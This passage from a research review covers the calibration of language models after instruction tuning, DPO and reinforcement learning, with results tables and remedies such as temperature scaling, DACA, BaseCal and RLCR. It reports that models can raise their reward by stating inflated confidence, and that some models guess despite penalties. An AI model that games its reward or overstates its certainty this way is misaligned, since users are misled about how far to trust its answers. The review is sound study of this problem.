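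The effect of tuning on calibration varied widely between models. ECE rose by 32 points in Gemma 3 4B and 20 points in Qwen3 4B, but by only 2 points in Llama 3.1 70B. The median increase was about 10 points.

The last column of the table helps to interpret these numbers. If a model gives every answer 100% confidence, its ECE equals its error rate. The tuned Gemma models had an ECE almost equal to their error rates, so their confidence was close to 100% on nearly every answer. The Llama models had an ECE of only about half their error rates, so their confidence was still below 100% on some answers.

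The paper describes scoring all four options, but Gemma 3 4B's ECE and Brier score suggest that only the chosen option was scored. A model that is certain of every answer and right on 58% of them has an ECE of about 0.42 on the chosen options but 0.21 on all four. The paper reports 0.421 for Gemma. This discrepancy does not affect the comparison between base and tuned models.

The sample also seems to have been small. The paper does not give the number of questions, but 15 of its 18 accuracy figures for this test correspond exactly to a whole number of correct answers out of 285, which would be five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Small samples inflate ECE. On 285 questions, a perfectly calibrated model with confidences spread evenly between 30% and 100% would have an ECE of roughly 0.05 by chance, which is close to what most of the base models scored.

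This bias is largest for well-calibrated models, so the small sample is more likely to have hidden part of the harm from tuning than to have created it. But the small sample also makes small changes uncertain, such as the 2-point increase in Llama 3.1 70B.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

The same researchers also asked the models directly about each proposed answer, using P(True), a stated percentage, and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". They proposed each of a question's four options in turn, so three of every four proposed answers were wrong.

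One version of the prompt placed the proposed answer in the assistant's turn, as though the model had just given it. Another placed it in the user's message with the question. The table shows the average ECE for the six models.

| Method | Base model | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, answer shown as the model's own | Tuned, answer shown as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
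| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Choice of phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Tuning made calibration worse under all three methods, so the harm extended beyond the probabilities of answer letters. The base models were well calibrated only on P(True). Their stated confidence was poorly calibrated, which fits the theoretical point that a model can learn to predict other people's statements of confidence without learning to describe its own confidence.

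The tuned models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. Average confidence was 16 points higher with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense call this ownership bias. They suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as a sign that it must have been confident, since otherwise it would have given a different answer. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect.

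The size of the effect varied widely. With phrases, the difference in confidence was 46 points for Qwen3 30B but less than 3 for Llama 3.1 70B. The average effect was in the same direction on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also showed the effect, and its ECE was 8 to 11 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own.

The experiment shows that placing an answer in the assistant's turn raises confidence, but the answer was not always the model's "own". In the main test, the researchers inserted all four options, including those the model would never have chosen. When they asked for a percentage or a phrase, they also had the model rate "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which could account for part of the difference.

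Presenting the answer as the user's own reduced the average ECE under every method. With P(True), this closed about half of the gap between the tuned models in their usual format and the base models. With phrases, it made the tuned models better calibrated than the base models.

This improvement may not carry over fully to the answers that users see. Only one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. With totals this high, lowering confidence in every option reduces ECE, even if it doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Users normally see only the option the model chose, which was right about 73% of the time. For those answers, the same reduction in confidence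 could help less or even make the model underconfident.

### Which stage does the harm

Measurements on a newer model suggest that preference tuning harms calibration, whereas Zhu and colleagues blamed instruction tuning. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three versions of Llama 3.1 8B that the research institute Ai2 had saved after successive stages of post-training. They used multiple-choice medical questions from MedMCQA and measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter.

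| Training completed | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised instruction tuning | 0.149 | 0.237 |
| The same, then DPO | 0.251 | 0.282 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 0.252 | 0.282 |

DPO raised ECE by 10 points, and reinforcement learning then left it unchanged. The effect of supervised tuning is less clear because this comparison did not include the base model. Luo and colleagues measured the base version of Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, on MedMCQA and found an ECE of 0.095. If the base version of Llama 3.1 has a similar ECE, supervised tuning added about 5 points, half as much as DPO. In the Mistral 7B models described in the previous section, most of the damage also appeared after DPO.

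A second paper from the same group, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared how confidence changes inside the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can convert the result at each layer into provisional probabilities for A, B, C and D. When both versions chose the same option, these probabilities stayed similar through the layers, but the tuned version ended up more confident. When they chose different options, the probabilities separated abruptly at an intermediate layer.

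Tuning can inflate a model's confidence without changing its answer or much of the processing that leads to it. This part of the miscalibration resembles the effect of a change in temperature. Fitting a single temperature correction to answers marked right or wrong reduced the tuned Llama model's ECE from 0.108 to 0.015. In Gemma 3 27B, it reduced ECE from 0.238 to 0.052, leaving more of the error.

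In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues at Amazon and the University of Southern California compared supervised tuning with reinforcement learning from the same starting point. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice commonsense questions and to classify messages as safe or unsafe, using 500 training examples for each task. Supervised tuning taught the models to give the correct label immediately, while in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the models reasoned before giving a label.

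The table shows ECE averaged over the three model sizes. The models trained on CommonsenseQA were also tested on OpenBookQA, and those trained on OpenAI's moderation data were also tested on XSTest, so two of the four tests used a different dataset from the one used in training.

| Test | Before training | After supervised tuning | After reinforcement learning | Error rate after reinforcement learning |
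|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 20% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 11% |
| XSTest | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 15% |

Supervised tuning greatly improved calibration, including on the unfamiliar tests. Reinforcement learning reduced ECE by less, and mainly because the models made fewer mistakes. Their ECE was almost the same as their error rate (last column), so they were still assigning nearly full confidence to every answer. Average accuracy was about 80% before training, 83% after supervised tuning and 86% after reinforcement learning.

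Supervised tuning also improved discrimination more often than reinforcement learning did. On the two safety tests, supervised tuning raised AUROC in five of six cases, while reinforcement learning raised it in three and lowered it in three. With reinforcement learning, the smallest model's AUROC on the moderation data fell from 0.72 to 0.57, not far above chance.

The starting models had already been instruction-tuned and were extremely overconfident, so these results do not show that reinforcement learning causes overconfidence. Yaldiz and colleagues argue, in line with the theory in the previous section, that reinforcement learning would make even a well-calibrated model overconfident, but they leave that experiment to future work. They also tested a KL penalty on the smallest model, which lowered ECE on CommonsenseQA only from 0.244 to 0.231. The penalty cannot be expected to correct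 overconfidence here, because it keeps the model close to an overconfident starting model.

The models compared also differed in more than their training objective, because only those trained by reinforcement learning reasoned before answering. To test what the label's probability means after reasoning, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different label. The models switched to the new label in 92% to 100% of cases and were still almost certain of it. This is direct evidence that token probability is a weak measure of confidence in reasoning models, as described earlier. Sampling the reasoning several times and comparing the answers could have revealed doubt that token probability misses.

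### Explanations for the disagreement

Synthetic data could explain why supervised tuning harmed calibration so much in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. They found that Alpaca's responses clustered tightly by meaning, while OpenAssistant's were more varied, and they suggest that training on such repetitive text encourages overconfidence. But the two datasets also differ in subject matter and style, and they did not vary the data's diversity while holding everything else fixed. Their results support the choice of data as a cause but don't show that its synthetic origin is responsible.

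There is stronger evidence that repeated passes through the data harm calibration. Zhu and colleagues measured the same model after each pass, and its calibration usually got worse. This fits the earlier point about classifiers trained repeatedly on small datasets. But when Yaldiz and colleagues trained models for up to five passes on only 500 examples, calibration improved. They used LoRA, which may have protected the models, and they reported the version that performed best on the test set, which would tend to exclude any that had deteriorated.

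The format of the question explains little of the average harm in these studies. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in next-token prediction, where there were no options to choose from, and Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense found that most of the increase in ECE occurred even without a chat template. The wording of the instructions has a modest effect. Luo and colleagues (2026) gave the tuned Llama 3.1 8B four wordings of the request for an answer letter, and its ECE ranged from 0.102 to 0.133. This 3-point difference is large enough to matter when comparing two similar models, but much smaller than the 10 points that DPO added to Ai2's model.

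The choice of confidence signal matters more. In Oh and Hwang's results, switching from the text of the options to their letters could turn an apparent improvement into harm. Yaldiz and colleagues found that the probability of a label meant something different after reasoning than it did in a direct answer. Comparisons between stages are therefore most reliable when every model answers the same way, as Ai2's three models did.

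The previous section explained that supervised tuning can harm calibration when the training examples differ from the test questions, and this could also explain why these results differ. Training on Alpaca teaches a model to predict how another model would respond to Alpaca's instructions, which does not directly train it to be calibrated on medical or legal exam questions. Yaldiz and colleagues used the same kind of loss but trained models to predict the correct answers to questions much like those in the tests, so the models could lower the loss by giving less probability to answers that were often wrong.

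This explanation accounts for how the same training objective can either harm or improve calibration, and it fits the good results on OpenBookQA, which resembles the training questions. But it does not predict that a mismatch will lead to overconfidence rather than underconfidence. Memorisation may explain the overconfidence, since a model that has become almost certain of its training responses may stay that confident on new questions. The models also differed before tuning. LLaMA was an untuned base model whose calibration could easily get worse, while the Qwen3 models were so overconfident that almost any spread in their probabilities would have improved their calibration.

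The increase after DPO in Ai2's model could also come partly from a mismatch in the data, since the data and the objective changed together, as they did in the Mistral models. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train copies of the same model on the same examples, each with a different objective.

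## Experiments on the causes of overconfidence and on remedies

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same model on the same prompts and changed only the reward model, which they suspected of favouring responses that state high confidence. Measurements of released models cannot provide this kind of controlled comparison. Other researchers have proposed three further causes of overconfidence: the people who compare answers dislike expressed doubt, preference tuning concentrates probability on one answer, and standard tests give no credit for "I don't know". Most of these proposals include a remedy.

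The success of a remedy is good evidence for a particular cause of overconfidence only if the remedy would have failed under a different cause. For example, training a model on graded answers can correct overconfidence whatever caused it, so its success doesn't identify the cause.

### Reward models that prefer high confidence

Leng and colleagues first tested reward models on RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They added an instruction to state a confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a random figure to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). In two of the tests, the reward model compared two copies of a response that differed only in this figure.

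The table shows results for two reward models and for Tulu 2 7B, a model tuned with DPO. For a DPO model, the change in a response's probability during tuning serves as an implicit reward. The last column shows the Llama 3 reward model after a correction described below.

| Share of comparisons in which the model preferred | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 7B (DPO) | Llama 3 8B reward model | The same, corrected |
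|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence, on two copies of the better response | 97% | 60% | 97% | 64% |
| High confidence, on two copies of the worse response | 87% | 59% | 94% | 38% |
| The worse response with high confidence over the better one with low | 59% | 36% | 52% | 31% |
| The worse response, with no confidence stated | 8% | 25% | 17% | 18% |

The reward model ArmoRM gave the worse of two responses the higher score 8% of the time when neither stated a confidence, but 59% of the time when the worse one stated high confidence and the better one low. A language model can therefore raise its reward from ArmoRM just by stating a higher confidence.

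The first remedy, PPO-M, corrects the reward model. (PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF.) Leng and colleagues gave an existing reward model four versions of each pair: the better and the worse response, each with high and with low confidence. They then trained it further to lower the penalty

−log σ(*R*(better, high) − *R*(better, low)) − log σ(*R*(worse, low) − *R*(worse, high)),

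where *R* is the reward and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)). The penalty falls when high confidence earns more on better responses and low confidence earns more on worse ones. This requires no answer key, only the judges' original preferences.

PPO-C keeps the original reward model and changes how training uses its score. It removes the stated confidence from the response, obtains the score *r* of what is left, and compares it with a running average of recent scores, *r̄*. With the stated confidence *s* rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the final reward is

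*r* + 2(*r* − *r̄*)(*s* − 0.5).

If the average is 1, a response that scores 2 receives 2.8 at a stated confidence of 0.9 and 1.2 at 0.1. A response that scores 0 receives −0.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.8 at 0.1.

Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on about 20,000 prompts. They tested both models on six question sets, including GSM8K, SciQ and TruthfulQA, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows averages over the 24 combinations.

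| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only (starting point) | 0.38 | 0.56 | 57% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.36 | 0.56 | 59% |
| PPO with some prompts that ask for confidence | 0.39 | 0.53 | 59% |
| PPO-M (the same prompts, corrected reward model) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 60% |
| PPO-C | 0.30 | 0.56 | 60% |

The third and fourth rows use the same prompts and differ only in the reward model. Correcting the reward model lowered ECE in all 24 combinations, which is direct evidence that a biased reward model can cause overconfident statements.

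The results of Leng and colleagues are weaker evidence that reward models' bias toward high stated confidence explains the overconfidence of ordinary assistants. Ordinary PPO raised ECE in only 11 of their 24 combinations and slightly lowered the average, although they describe it as harming calibration. The bias did more harm when the training prompts asked for confidence, because the model then stated scores that training could inflate.

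Both remedies reduced error on the six test sets, which neither had used in training, but most of the error remained and discrimination hardly improved. This may be partly because PPO-C's reward is linear in *s*, so the best stated confidence is always 0 or 1, as with the absolute-difference score.

A version for DPO worked better, reducing average ECE on Mistral 7B from 0.36 to 0.22 and raising AUROC from 0.56 to 0.63. However, further ordinary DPO on the same pairs reduced ECE to 0.28, so more than half of the improvement in calibration came from the additional training data.

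### Judges who mark down doubt

Reward models learn from comparisons made by judges, so the models' bias may start with those judges. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) investigated this possibility for confidence expressed in words. They divided expressions into strengtheners, such as "I'm certain it's", and weakeners, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Statements with neither count as plain.

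One study compared base, instruction-tuned and RLHF versions of GPT-3, and the base and chat versions of Llama 2. When asked to answer questions and express their certainty, the base and instruction-tuned models used more weakeners (expressions of uncertainty) than strengtheners (expressions of certainty). The RLHF models used more strengtheners.

Zhou and colleagues then tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions about capital cities, each with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82 and those expressing doubt −1.86. Under the usual formula for reward models, the 5.9-point gap between plain and doubtful openings implies that a judge would prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time.

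The judges' preferences were much milder. In the four datasets behind this reward model, weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, judges chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones.

The reward model may have exaggerated a small preference, which preference tuning could then exaggerate further. But the test may also have inflated the reward model's penalty, because the openings contained no answer and the reward model had little to score except the expression of certainty.

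The datasets also don't show that judges object to hedging itself. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed uncertainty were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty. If the datasets have a similar pattern, judges may have rejected hedged texts for their mistakes. To rule this out, researchers would have to show judges the same answer with and without the hedge.

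These results agree with Leng and colleagues' finding that expressing low confidence lowers a response's reward. The two sets of results differ on whether high confidence raises it, since the OpenAssistant model scored emphatic openings well below plain ones. The difference could come from the reward models or from how the responses expressed confidence, because a line reading "Confidence: 9" is unlike a phrase such as "I'm certain it's".

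Zhou and colleagues suggest training judges to notice this bias and adding more expressions of doubt to the preference data. They tested neither remedy, and they warn that simply swapping the labels on some pairs could introduce new biases.

### Preference collapse

Tuning could make a model overconfident even if the human judges were unbiased. It can turn a mild preference into near certainty, as the formula for a reward with a KL penalty showed. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) calls this preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, a collapsed model might give A 99% of their combined probability. Xiao and colleagues argue that the same thing happens on multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is correct.

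Their remedy is calibration-aware fine-tuning. The basic version is supervised training on questions with the correct letter as the target. They applied it to four models tuned with RLHF or DPO, using 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA. A second version raises accuracy further by also training the model to predict the text of the questions, and it adds a penalty for miscalibration. The procedure sorts the training questions into bins by confidence and measures the accuracy in each bin, and the penalty pulls the model's confidence towards that accuracy.

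They tested the models on 2,000 more questions from the same three sets and on 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions they had kept out of training. The table shows averages over the four models.

| | ECE, same sets | ECE, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, same sets | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 0.17 | 0.12 | 58% | 68% |
| With a temperature correction | 0.08 | 0.08 | 58% | 68% |
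| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.04 | 60% | 73% |
| The version with a calibration penalty | 0.08 | 0.07 | 78% | 72% |

The basic version improved both calibration and accuracy in all four models. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a theory of two regimes, separated by the highest accuracy a model can reach while remaining perfectly calibrated. A model below that threshold can become calibrated without losing accuracy, while a model above it will always have some calibration error. They conclude that preference-tuned models usually fall below the threshold, and that the version with a calibration penalty pushes them above it.

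The first half of this claim fits the results. The threshold is harder to interpret, because a model can in principle be calibrated at any level of accuracy. Xiao and colleagues say the threshold depends on current architectures and training methods, and they do not specify its value, so the trade-off they observed may reflect how they trained the models.

In another experiment, they trained the model with only the calibration penalty. The model drifted towards random guessing and reached an ECE near zero with an accuracy of 25%, so they could not train for ECE alone.

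The remedy's success is only weak evidence that preference collapse causes overconfidence. Supervised training penalises confident mistakes whatever their cause, and Yaldiz and colleagues got similar improvements from it without assuming that preference collapse was responsible. A better test would be to vary the amount of collapse during preference tuning and check whether calibration on letters changes.

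The remedy carried over to ARC-Challenge, but that set also consists of multiple-choice science questions, much like OpenBookQA. Fine-tuning gave Olmo 2 7B an ECE of 0.02 there, compared with 0.12 for a simple temperature correction, but for Vicuna 7B the temperature correction did slightly better. The 20-point rise in accuracy from the version with a penalty did not carry over, and that version was no more accurate than the basic one.

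### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined the tests developers use to judge their models, as well as the training objective. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed reward guessing, because they mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades responses on a scale, but even there an admission of ignorance may score below a fair response that contains false statements.

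They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions of each test. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The preprint prints this penalty as 2, a slip that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects. A guess with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

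| Chance of being right | Expected score under plain accuracy | Expected score with a threshold of 0.75 | Score for "I don't know" under either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.75 | +0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.9 | +0.6 | 0 |

Some examinations for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. The newer part of the proposal is stating the threshold in each question. A model then does best under every penalty by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds that threshold. If the threshold is not stated, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want these rules in the main benchmarks because a separate test of honesty would have little effect if models still lost points for honesty everywhere else.

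They argue from incentives and did not test the argument by training models under different marking schemes. Changing the instructions alone appears to do little. *Honesty over Accuracy*, a 2025 paper, tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties as high as 100 points for a wrong answer. At that level, answering improves the expected score only if the model is more than 99% likely to be right. The paper calls the models' behaviour "penalty-blind". This is consistent with the idea that training for accuracy alone teaches models to guess, but a model that cannot estimate its own chance of being right would behave the same way.

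Training with the threshold rule could change the habit. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent reward of 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The expected reward for answering is then *p* − *t*, where *p* is the probability that the answer is right. The paper points out that this gives the model an incentive to abstain but does not guarantee that it can estimate *p* accurately. For example, a model that learns to abstain at random on a quarter of questions is more cautious but no better calibrated.

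### Temperature scaling

If tuning mostly inflates a model's confidence, a developer can reduce it without retraining the model. Temperature scaling does this with a single number, the temperature. The developer collects questions with known answers, computes the model's probabilities at different temperatures, and keeps the temperature that gives the lowest log loss. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns a split of 95% to 5% into 76% to 24%, and a split of 99% to 1% into 86% to 14%. The favoured option stays the same, so accuracy does too. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes this temperature from the one users set by hand to make a chatbot's text more or less varied.

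A more flexible correction could adjust every token's score separately or mix the scores. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) notes that the fully flexible version, which multiplies the scores by a matrix, is impractical for large vocabularies. With 100,000 tokens, the matrix would have 10 billion entries.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that the same temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the tuned model's confidence on all three of their question sets. A single temperature could not have done this if tuning had scrambled the model's confidence or distorted it differently on each subject. However, they called this a quick experiment and cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that temperature cannot undo. Temperature scaling also does not always suffice for other kinds of confidence. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4's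 stated probabilities kept their advantage over its sampled probabilities even after the sampled ones were temperature-scaled.

Temperature scaling says nothing about why a model became overconfident. Its success shows only that most of the error was of a simple kind.

Temperature scaling also works poorly when the new questions differ in difficulty from those used to fit the temperature. Suppose a model gives 98% confidence to every answer. If it is right on 90% of the questions used for fitting, the correction lowers its confidence to 90%. On a harder set where it is right half the time, it is still overconfident by 40 percentage points. *BaseCal* measured this effect by fitting a temperature on one of four sets of factual questions and testing it on the others. ECE was 0.089 higher on average than when the temperature was fitted on the same set.

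### The base model as a reference

Temperature scaling needs labeled data, which is expensive in fields such as medicine. Luo and colleagues (2025) developed DACA, a method that chooses the temperature using a base model's confidence instead of labels, since base models are often well calibrated.

Luo and colleagues found that choosing the temperature that brings a tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's makes the tuned model underconfident. This happens because of questions on which the two models choose different answers. Suppose a question has four options, and the tuned model chooses B while the base model chooses A and gives B only 15%. No temperature can lower the tuned model's probability for B below 25%, so the fit keeps raising the temperature without limit. The tuned model is also right more often on average, so the base model's low probability for B is a poor guide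 to the tuned model's accuracy. DACA therefore fits the temperature only on questions where the two models agree.

On MMLU, DACA reduced the ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086. Ordinary temperature scaling, using a few labeled questions per subject, reduced it to 0.097. Luo and colleagues also applied DACA to the three stages of Ai2's version of Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions, where DPO had raised ECE by 10 points.

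| Training completed | ECE before | ECE after DACA | Brier score before | Brier score after DACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised instruction tuning | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| The same, then DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

After the correction, the Brier scores are almost identical. The Brier score also depends on accuracy and discrimination, so DPO seems to have done little or no harm on these questions beyond changing the scale of the confidence scores, unless a gain in accuracy hid a loss of discrimination.

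DACA works even without the tuned model's own base version. With Gemma 3 12B as the reference, it reduced the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070. The reference probably supplied an estimate of how hard the questions were. It cannot have restored something that GPT-4o lost in tuning, because the two models come from different companies. For a new kind of question, DACA needs a fresh sample of questions to fit the temperature, but they don't need marked answers.

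*BaseCal* uses the base model more directly and also works on free-form answers. In one version, the tuned model writes an answer, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens. This requires running a second model. The other version takes less compute. It trains a linear projection (a single matrix plus a constant) to convert the tuned model's final activations into an estimate of the base model's. The base model's output layer then turns this estimate into probabilities. Neither version needs marked answers or changes the text that users see.

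The table shows results for the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google queries) and MMLU. All rows are based on the same answers.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: Brier | Natural Questions: ECE | Natural Questions: Brier | MMLU: ECE | MMLU: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model's token probabilities | 0.173 | 0.209 | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.107 | 0.215 |
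| The same, temperature fitted to marked answers | 0.023 | 0.170 | 0.046 | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Base model reads the answer | 0.031 | 0.172 | 0.246 | 0.235 | 0.038 | 0.147 |
| Projection | 0.039 | 0.185 | 0.249 | 0.236 | 0.034 | 0.150 |

On TriviaQA, rescaling the tuned model's probabilities did as well as using the base model, which again suggests that tuning only changed the scale. On MMLU, the two methods had a similar ECE, but using the base model gave a much lower Brier score. Since the answers were the same, the difference must come mainly from discrimination. DACA, which also adjusts only the temperature, had a Brier score of 0.180 on MMLU, so how the temperature was fitted does not explain the whole gap.

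The projection did almost as well on MMLU as the base model, although in use it draws only on the tuned model's activations. The tuned model therefore still contained information about which answers were right, but its output probabilities no longer fully reflected it. *BaseCal* concludes that calibration information is "not entirely lost during post-training". In Olmo 2 7B, the projection reduced ECE on TriviaQA at every stage tested, from 0.163 to 0.058 after supervised tuning, from 0.196 to 0.027 after DPO, and from 0.212 to 0.031 after the final stage of reinforcement learning.

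The projection transferred to other sets of factual questions with no average increase in ECE, whereas temperature scaling's ECE rose by 0.089. The projection is therefore steadier, but not necessarily better calibrated. Before transfer, its ECE for Llama averaged about 0.20 over the four sets, compared with about 0.06 for temperature scaling, which would still be at only about 0.15 after the increase. The projection keeps the base model's errors, which were large on Natural Questions, while a temperature fitted to marked answers can also correct those errors.

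### Rewards for accurate statements of confidence

All of these corrections leave the model's own statements as they were. To change what a model tells its users, developers can include the accuracy of its stated confidence in the reward. A method called RLCR does this with the Brier score. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence, the reward is

*z* − (*c* − *z*)².

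A right answer stated with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward works out as

*p*² − (*c* − *p*)².

The second term is zero only when the model states its true chance of success, and the first term grows as the model becomes more accurate. The reward therefore encourages honesty without giving the model a reason to answer wrongly and admit it.

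Wang and colleagues compared RLCR with four other methods that reward calibrated statements: ReDoubt, DCPO, CoCA and C3RL. They started from Qwen3-8B each time and trained it on mathematics. ReDoubt first trains the model to answer correctly, then trains only its confidence, leaving its reasoning unchanged. DCPO is the method of Ma and colleagues, whose criticism of rewards for correctness is discussed above. The table shows averages over eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions, such as trivia and reading comprehension.

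| Training | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other questions | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| ReDoubt | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| CoCA | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| DCPO | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| C3RL | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

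Rewarding only correct answers left the model badly overconfident. Adding the Brier term to the reward more than halved ECE on mathematics, with no loss of accuracy. This supports the theoretical claim that reinforcement learning calibrates a model's stated confidence only if the reward depends on how accurate that confidence is. The experiment does not show that rewarding correctness creates overconfidence, because the released model was already overconfident before this training.

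The choice of reward matters, since C3RL achieved little. DCPO had the lowest ECE on mathematics, but ReDoubt and CoCA did better on other questions. All five methods did worse on unfamiliar kinds of question than on mathematics. Four of them still beat the released model on those unfamiliar questions, but their errors of 24 to 32 points were too large for users to rely on the stated percentages.

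Wang and colleagues trace part of the remaining error to how the model reports confidence before training. Reinforcement learning can only reward figures that the model produces, and the released model rarely produces low ones. They prove that the push towards each figure is proportional to how often the model already uses it. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model gives 95% as its confidence 99 times out of 100 and 40% once. By their formula, the push towards 40% is about 25 times weaker than if the model gave the two figures equally often.

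A model trained with RLCR showed the effect. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

CalibSFT, a remedy for overconfidence, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. For each question, the method samples 50 responses from the model and calculates the share that are correct. Each response's target confidence is halfway between that share and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are correct, the correct responses get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target equals the success rate of 0.6. The method then selects responses so that each target value appears equally often. The model learns to state confidence from all the selected responses but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

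Starting from CalibSFT lowered ECE for all five methods on both kinds of question, to between 0.17 and 0.19 on the unfamiliar ones. On those questions, CalibSFT without reinforcement learning had an ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.61, below the released model's AUROC of 0.66. Supervised training had taught the model to state lower confidence, but not to identify which of its answers to unfamiliar questions warranted it.

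The results support the explanation that a narrow range of starting figures limits later training, because CalibSFT changes the starting point without changing the rewards. But it also trains the model further on its own success rates, which could help for other reasons. The reinforcement learning algorithm may also cause some of the remaining error. Wang and colleagues describe it as GRPO with rewards divided by their standard deviation, and *Uncalibrated Reasoning* found that this division made predictions overconfident. Repeating the comparison without the division would show how much of the error comes from the algorithm.

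## Calibration of the models now in use

Developers rarely publish calibration charts like those OpenAI released for GPT-4. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for calibration figures in the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3. They found none, although the developers reported results on dozens of tests of ability and safety. They call the review an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. They also did not cover the newest releases, so we don't know from their review whether later documents such as OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) include calibration figures.

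OpenAI publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. On the day it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave the rate as 4.2%, then changed it to 2% a few hours later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). In the same revision, it lowered the figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said the changes gave its best estimate of how the available model performs. Even a stable rate of false statements would not measure calibration, because it leaves out how confident the model was.

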